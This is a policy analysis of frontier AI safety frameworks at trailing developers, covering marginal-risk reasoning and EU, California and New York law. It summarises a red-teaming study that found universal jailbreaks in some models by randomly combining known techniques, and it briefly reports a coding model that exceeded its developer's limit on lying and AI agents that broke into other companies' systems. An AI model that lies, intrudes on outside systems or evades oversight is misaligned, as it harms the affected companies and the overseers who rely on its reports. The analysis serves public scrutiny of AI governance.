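If these premises hold, a company whose models trail the frontier can reasonably publish a short framework that includes a trigger for doing more. The Frontier Model Forum argues that triggers keep developers from investing in safeguards too early or too late. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats an open model as adding minimal risk when it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and available. It recommends the heaviest testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

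Having fewer users limits the harm a model does by accident, for example by giving bad medical advice. A small user base is less reassuring about weapons, since a single customer could be enough to cause harm.

### Marginal risk

The claim that a trailing model adds little danger is about marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk at some baseline. Safety engineers traditionally assess how likely and how severe a harm is, before and after safeguards, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. AI developers increasingly focus on how much risk their model adds to a baseline.

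The answer depends on whether the baseline is fixed or moving, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. Amazon, for example, compares its models with "existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other companies' models.

Companies with more extensive frameworks also take competitors' models into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this at six companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and the three leading developers. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Microsoft and Amazon set no such conditions, and they make the comparison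 earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous. A model that adds little to the risk from existing models may therefore never reach a threshold, and outsiders wouldn't learn why.

A second dangerous model adds no risk only if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. For instance, an attacker may know only the more famous product, or may use each model for the part of the job it does best.

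The argument is even weaker for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, so the later developer adds almost as much risk as the earlier one.

When several developers each pose a high risk, the marginal risk from any one of them can be perversely small. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2%, and removing any one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each could truthfully claim to add just 3.2 percentage points. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* attacks this kind of reasoning, complaining that the concept of marginal risk "justifies unacceptable risk-taking".

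Small increases in risk also accumulate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. If each release were 5% riskier than the last, the risk would double after about fifteen releases, although no single increase would look alarming. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

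Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who became ill after exposure to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five operators responsible.

The argument from marginal risk is sound if the same help is easy to get elsewhere and the company has checked this. A company that only cites its place in a ranking hasn't shown that the help is easy to get elsewhere.

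### When a weaker model is more dangerous

Ranking models by ability leaves out their safeguards. Suppose a leading model would raise an attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points, but its safeguards stop 99% of attackers. A weaker model would raise the chance by only two points, but its safeguards stop only half of attackers. On average, an attacker would gain 0.1 percentage points from the stronger model and one point from the weaker one.

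*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports differences in safeguards large enough to matter in this way. In July 2026, their team at the research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

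| Model | Intelligence Index | Universal jailbreaks found by random search | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 0 | None found |
| Grok 4.5 | 56 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 18 | $278 |

The index scores are from SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). Grok 4.5 was somewhat less capable than the two models above it, but an attacker could get past its safeguards for the price of a restaurant meal. SpaceXAI reported that, in its own tests, Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of standard jailbreak attempts. These results are compatible because an attacker needs only one trick that works, and the average can be low even if a few tricks nearly always work.

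Some points favour xAI. When experts chose the combinations, they found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in Grok 4.5, compared with ten in Grok 4.3. The results don't cover the two models xAI has released since. Google DeepMind is one of the leading three, so Gemini's poor result shows that a fuller framework doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

### Catching up, triggers and cost

A company behind the frontier can catch up quickly. xAI released Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5 and gained five points on the index. A company that reviewed its precautions once a year could miss several gains of this size.

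Trailing companies have the advantage of seeing the leaders' results first. If OpenAI reports that a model can help novices with biological weapons, a company six months behind knows roughly when its own models may be able to do the same. It could promise to have tests and safeguards ready by then. None of the nine companies is known to have made such a promise.

The existing triggers are less useful because outsiders can't see Magic's scores, Microsoft no longer defines which result leads to further investigation, and Amazon has no warning level below its very high thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such buffers between tests and thresholds among the ways frameworks differ.

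Cost is a reasonable argument for lighter frameworks at Magic and Cohere, but not at Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia. An uplift study with hundreds of participants costs a small company about as much as a large one. Many precautions are much cheaper. Based on the prices in the FAR.AI study, its random search probably cost only a few thousand dollars per model, and the study's minimum standard relies on defences that other developers have already described publicly. A company could also put one executive in charge of risk at little expense, yet the median score for this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* was zero.

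### The case for minimal compliance

The Seoul commitments set a deadline but no standard of quality, and companies faced no penalty for missing the deadline. Critics, and perhaps courts, can also use every precise promise against the company that made it. Safeguards take time and money, and a stricter company may worry about falling behind its competitors. A rational company would therefore publish the least that counts as a framework.

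This argument doesn't easily explain why companies published anything. Mistral and Inflection didn't, and no government is known to have punished them, so the other companies presumably had further reasons. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff. But a company that only wanted the reputation might prefer a long, polished document to a short one.

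A short framework is poor evidence that a company is doing only the minimum to comply. Amazon has tested models under its short framework, while Nvidia's detailed scoring formula does little to limit severe risks.

Vagueness is only slightly better evidence that a framework is minimal, since even Anthropic and OpenAI scored poorly on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that the field lacks clear methods for deciding what risk is acceptable. An honest author might be vague for that reason.

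It is more suspicious when a company deletes a precise limit or leaves out a major risk without explaining why. A company that had considered what was proportionate should be able to give its reasons in a paragraph. SaferAI found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for justifying why they left out risks.

Late publication is, if anything, evidence against deliberate minimal compliance. The deadline was the clearest requirement in the commitments, so a company trying to do only the minimum would have met it. Missing it suggests disorganisation or indifference.

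### What each explanation predicts

The companies' later behaviour is better evidence than the length or style of their documents.

| Question | If the framework is proportionate | If it is minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Do duties grow as models improve? | Yes, before the models become dangerous | Only on paper, or not at all |
| What happens when a model reaches a limit? | The company holds it back or adds safeguards | The company releases it anyway or changes the limit |
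| Does the company publish results unprompted? | Yes, including unflattering ones | Only after criticism or when a rule requires it |
| What happens when a law arrives? | Little, because the company already does most of what it requires | The company adds what the law requires and stops there |

### xAI

xAI advertised Grok 4.6 as having "frontier intelligence", so a proportionate framework would have to be about as demanding as those of the leading three.

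xAI's duties grew in June 2026, when it added risks and a proper assessment procedure, but it also dropped its numerical limits. It had earlier released a coding model that clearly exceeded one of them. SaferAI's researchers also point out that Grok 4 exceeded the example limits for cyberattack tests in xAI's draft. Those examples weren't binding, but a company trying to match its duties to its models' abilities would have explained why the next version left them out.

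The timing of xAI's revisions also fits minimal compliance, since the company adapted the December version to California's new law and the June version to the EU Code.

Minimal compliance doesn't explain everything xAI has done. xAI added filters for biological and chemical weapons though it had published no limit that required them, and its recent model cards report results that got worse. It may also sincerely believe that other developers' models refuse too much. In the Grok 4.6 card, it writes that it wants to "preserve legitimate uses of the model", including scientific research and AI research. A company with that view might choose light duties even for a very capable model without trying to save effort, though the duties would still be too light if the view were wrong.

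### Amazon

Amazon's conduct is better evidence of a proportionate approach than its framework is. Amazon paid for the large study of Nova 2.0 Lite, reported the awkward result on radiological weapons and strengthened its filters in response, which a company doing the minimum would be unlikely to do.

Amazon's framework itself gives less reason for confidence. Its thresholds are high and neither Nova model crossed one, so nobody has seen whether Amazon would hold back a product it wanted to sell.

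Ergo is a harder test of whether Amazon's framework is proportionate. In July 2026, eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Amazon was cutting back several Nova models, including Premier, to focus on a new frontier model. Ergo followed in December. If Amazon's duties grow with its models' abilities, Ergo should get at least as thorough a public report as Nova 2.0 Lite, including tests of what people can do after removing its safeguards. Without such a report, Amazon will have published less about Ergo than about Nova 2.0 Lite, even though Ergo is stronger and Amazon can't recall it.

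### Cohere

Cohere has perhaps the best claim to lighter duties, because it is small, sells mainly to businesses, and isn't known to have a model near the frontier. But it instead justified leaving out catastrophic risks by arguing that the research on them was too immature, a reason that would apply to a company of any size.

Cohere's framework also has no trigger for doing more as its models improve, and a short document needs one to be proportionate. METR found no testing schedule in it, no commitment to bring out a model's full abilities and no conditions for halting development. Magic is also a small company, but its framework includes both a trigger and a commitment to halt.

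Even so, Cohere seems to have written a sincere framework, though for a different purpose from the one agreed at Seoul. It explained its disagreement at some length and described risks that its customers actually face. Copying vague sentences about biological weapons from another company would probably have earned it a better score.

### Where the evidence runs out

When a company publishes nothing, the predictions can't show whether its framework is proportionate or minimal. Cohere would have no dangerous results to report if its models were harmless, or if it had never tested whether they could help with weapons. The same is true of Microsoft's screening of its own models.

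The prediction about law is also weaker than it looks, because frontier laws apply mainly to the largest models. A company may therefore come under them at about the time its models become dangerous enough to need stricter rules. xAI could have revised its framework in June because of European requirements, Grok's progress, or both. The reason for a revision would be clearer if a company tightened its framework well before a law applied to it.

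Both explanations can be true of the same company. Executives who believe their models are safe will see little reason to write more than the promise requires. Outsiders could learn the most if a company's model reached one of the company's own capability thresholds, because the company would then have to delay a product or visibly break its word. None of the nine is known to have announced that a model has reached one.

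## What changed when European and American law required frameworks

When the nine companies made their Seoul commitments, no government could fine them for a missing or broken framework. That has changed for developers of the largest models, who now have legal duties under the EU AI Act and California's TFAIA. xAI and Microsoft revised their public frameworks to fit these laws. The other seven companies are not known to have done so. Both revisions added duties, but Microsoft also reduced one of its earlier promises to the legal minimum.

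### What the European Union requires

The AI Act's basic duties for developers of general-purpose models are to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* describes general-purpose models as those that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train.

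According to the European Commission, developers of models with systemic risk must also notify it of these models, evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. A model below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations can still be classed as having systemic risk because of its effect on the European market.

The EU Code of Practice came out in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose AI models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. The public may see very little of the frameworks these developers send to the AI Office. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on this chapter, has the developer publish only summaries, and only "as necessary". The Seoul commitments were stricter about publication.

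These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Commission can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

### What California and New York require

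California's law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists ten topics that these developers' published frameworks must cover, including how they set thresholds, use outside assessors and manage the risk from using their own models internally.

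By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. A model card can serve as this report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use.

The most important change is that a large developer must comply with its own framework. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the California bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the State Assembly.

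New York's RAISE Act started out as a different kind of law, but the state amended it in March 2026 to resemble California's. The text (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same computation and revenue thresholds. But California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so a vague framework may be harder to defend in New York.

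| | EU AI Act | California's TFAIA | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same as California |
| Framework | Goes to the AI Office under the Code | Public; yearly review | Public and detailed; yearly review |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
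| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York will also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and to help pay for a new office that oversees the law. The office can write further rules, a power California's agency mostly lacks, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out.

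Both states define incidents narrowly. An incident generally has to involve death, injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. None of Grok's public failures described earlier would clearly qualify, so neither law would have required xAI to report them.

### Which companies fall below the limits

Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM easily exceed the American revenue threshold, so the main duties apply to them if they use enough computation. xAI probably exceeds it too, because the revenue of its owner, SpaceX, counts towards its total. xAI has also said its framework complies with California's law, which suggests it considers itself covered.

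Cohere, Mistral, Magic, Inflection and IBM are not known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the American laws probably don't require any of them to have a framework. Mistral, Cohere or IBM could have a model above the European threshold, which is ten times lower.

A developer can cross California's limit after pre-training. If it uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. Microsoft counted only pre-training in its first framework, so the same model would have stayed below Microsoft's limit of 10²⁶.

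In California, a small developer above the computation limit but below the revenue limit must publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state has little means of enforcing these duties.

In setting the limits, California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and that developers should take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. They also accepted that models from smaller or trailing companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law.

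Computation is a reasonable starting point but only a rough measure of danger. As training becomes more efficient, a trailing company might train a model more capable than any the legislators had seen and still stay below the limit. The law partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered, which they often can't do now.

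### Who signed the EU Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including five of the nine covered here. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

| Company | EU Code | Public framework since the laws took effect |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Revised for California in December 2025; rewritten around the EU Code in June 2026 |
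| Microsoft | Signed | Revised in February 2026 for all three laws |
| Amazon | Signed | No known revision |
| Cohere | Signed | No known revision |
| IBM | Signed | None known |
| Mistral | Signed | None known |
| Nvidia | Not listed | No known revision for these laws |
| Magic | Not listed | No known revision |
| Inflection | Not listed | None known |

xAI's choice was unusual because it accepted the chapter with the heaviest safety duties and rejected the two that apply to every developer. It must still meet the law's requirements on transparency and copyright, but has to show this in some other way. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies outside the Code don't get the same legal certainty.

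The signatures of Cohere and IBM may affect only their paperwork on transparency and copyright. The European Commission says a company with no systemic-risk model, and no plans to build one, can choose whether to apply the safety chapter. If it does, it should specify which models it will include. Neither Cohere nor IBM is known to have named any models.

Amazon's signature is harder to interpret because its public framework covers three of the Code's subjects only in part and omits harmful manipulation. Amazon may have sent the AI Office a fuller document, but the public has only the February 2025 text.

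Nvidia was free not to sign the Code. But Nemotron 3 Ultra is almost certainly a general-purpose model under the EU's definition, so if Nvidia offers it in Europe, the company needs another way to show that it complies.

### What xAI and Microsoft added

xAI dated its first revision 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), several of the law's ten topics get about a sentence each. On standards, for example, xAI names three sets of guidelines that it consults. On internal use, it promises to review "catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". The law asks about much the same thing in similar words. xAI doesn't explain who does the review or what result would stop the rollout.

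The European rules seem to have had a larger effect on xAI, which rewrote its framework in June 2026. The new framework is still less demanding than METR's template on some points. The template calls for developers to fully reassess their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, whereas xAI promises to do this only once a year. The template also covers access for independent evaluators and estimates of when models will reach higher levels of risk, but xAI's framework has no section on either. METR warns that its template may not match the Code exactly, and xAI may have given the AI Office more detail.

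| Subject | xAI before | xAI after | Microsoft before | Microsoft after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Covered | Covered | Not tracked separately | Tracked, without thresholds |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Covered, with little detail | Not tracked | Tracked, without thresholds |
| Reports to authorities | Police only, at xAI's discretion | Incident reports where the law requires them | Not promised | Incident reports, as appropriate |
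| Internal use | No specific review in August 2025 | Review before wide use; since June, use only if risks are acceptable | No separate procedure | No separate procedure, though screening starts during training |

Microsoft was more open than xAI about adapting its framework to the laws. For example, it now promises to publish material changes within 30 days, which matches California's deadline.

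But Microsoft also used the laws to justify doing less. It had promised to review its framework every six months and now promises a review every twelve, the longest interval that California allows. In its log, Microsoft describes this as aligning with "regulatory obligations". The law sets only a minimum, so Microsoft could have kept its old schedule. The change shows that a company can replace a stricter voluntary promise with the legal minimum, though one fewer review a year may not matter much.

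Both companies added topics when rules or the Code called for them, which fits minimal compliance better than proportionality. But some of the topics were also new to other developers, and a sensible company might wait for an agreed European list before rewriting its framework.

### A legal reason to be vague

In August 2025, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, and it faced no legal penalty. From January 2026, California's law could have fined xAI up to $1 million for a similar breach if the model was large enough for the law to apply.

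California's law gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, because it punishes a company for breaking its own rules but lets the company choose them. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk, a required test or a minimum standard for safeguards. A developer that promises to keep risk "acceptable" would be much harder to sue than one that promises to keep a score below 50%, because exceeding 50% would clearly violate the law.

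xAI dropped both of its numerical limits six months after the law took effect. This may have been a coincidence, because it was reorganising the whole document around the EU Code at the time. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company owned by SpaceX, although a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine.

California law partly remedies this by requiring a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. Dropping the two limits was surely a material change, but xAI is not known to have explained it.

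### Other duties that may apply

California's rule on transparency reports raises a similar question about Grok 4.5, whose model card is dated six days after the launch. If the model exceeded the computation limit, xAI had to publish a summary of its risk assessments by launch day. It may have published one elsewhere or released an earlier version of the card.

The Grok 4.6 card refers to thresholds that aren't in xAI's published framework. It is unclear whether this breaks the law, which forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer carries out its framework but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If xAI has a fuller internal version, it could argue that the card was referring to that one.

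Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December without a known safety report. If Ergo took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, California law required Amazon to publish at least a summary of its assessments by that date. Releasing the weights counts as deployment because the law's definition includes letting others copy or modify a model. If Ergo was below the threshold, the law didn't require a report, however capable the model is.

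In June, xAI removed from its framework the promise that employees could report concerns anonymously. The law also requires large developers in California to offer an anonymous channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. But this protects only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and an ordinary engineer who noticed a problem with Grok might not qualify.

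Neither state has done much to regulate models that a company hosts for others. DWT notes that a company that only hosts or deploys another developer's model isn't a frontier developer under New York's law. The law therefore doesn't cover Microsoft's sales of Grok or Amazon's sales of Claude, and neither do the two companies' own frameworks.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties.

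The EU asked more than 30 developers to detail their practices, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name them to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission lists only 22 signatories of the Code, including xAI, so at least nine of the recipients must have been outside it. Companies that did not sign, such as Nvidia, can evidently still be questioned.

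A request for information does not imply wrongdoing. The Commission went further with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other companies' systems. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission was investigating both by October. Lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act applies to such cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission as still questioning the two companies in late November. None of the nine companies is known to have faced a comparable inquiry under the AI Act. The Commission's investigation of Grok's sexualised images concerns X's duties under a different law.

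The Commission has strong powers but few people to use them. In September, a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will probably focus mostly on the leading developers and on companies that have had a public incident. A company that trails the leaders and has had no such incident could wait a long time for anyone to examine its framework closely.

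California is not known to have penalised anyone under the TFAIA. Outsiders can't tell which of the nine companies have reported incidents or sent in assessments of internal use, because the law exempts these documents from public records requests. The state will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027, without naming the companies.

### Company positions and pending bills

xAI announced in July 2025 that it supported AI safety and would sign the Code's safety chapter. In the same statement, it objected to other parts of the European rules, especially those on copyright, as harmful to innovation. The American government was also critical and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Companies had a practical reason to sign as well, because they expected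 less scrutiny and smaller fines.

In California, the Assembly's analysis of the bill listed Anthropic as a supporter and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. According to AGORA's copy of the law, it does not apply where federal law overrides it. That could matter because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. As of 10 November, New York's law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026).

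Some legislators want to go further. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a federal AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Under their proposal, a four-day violation could cost $1 million, as much as California's maximum penalty.

New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE amendments, introduced a bill in May 2026 that would have the state set minimum standards for frameworks. Its stated purpose is to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, 2026). Another of his bills concerns outside verifiers, who would check whether a developer complies with its framework. With minimum standards, a company could no longer satisfy the law just by following rules it wrote for itself, so vague promises would be less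 useful to it.
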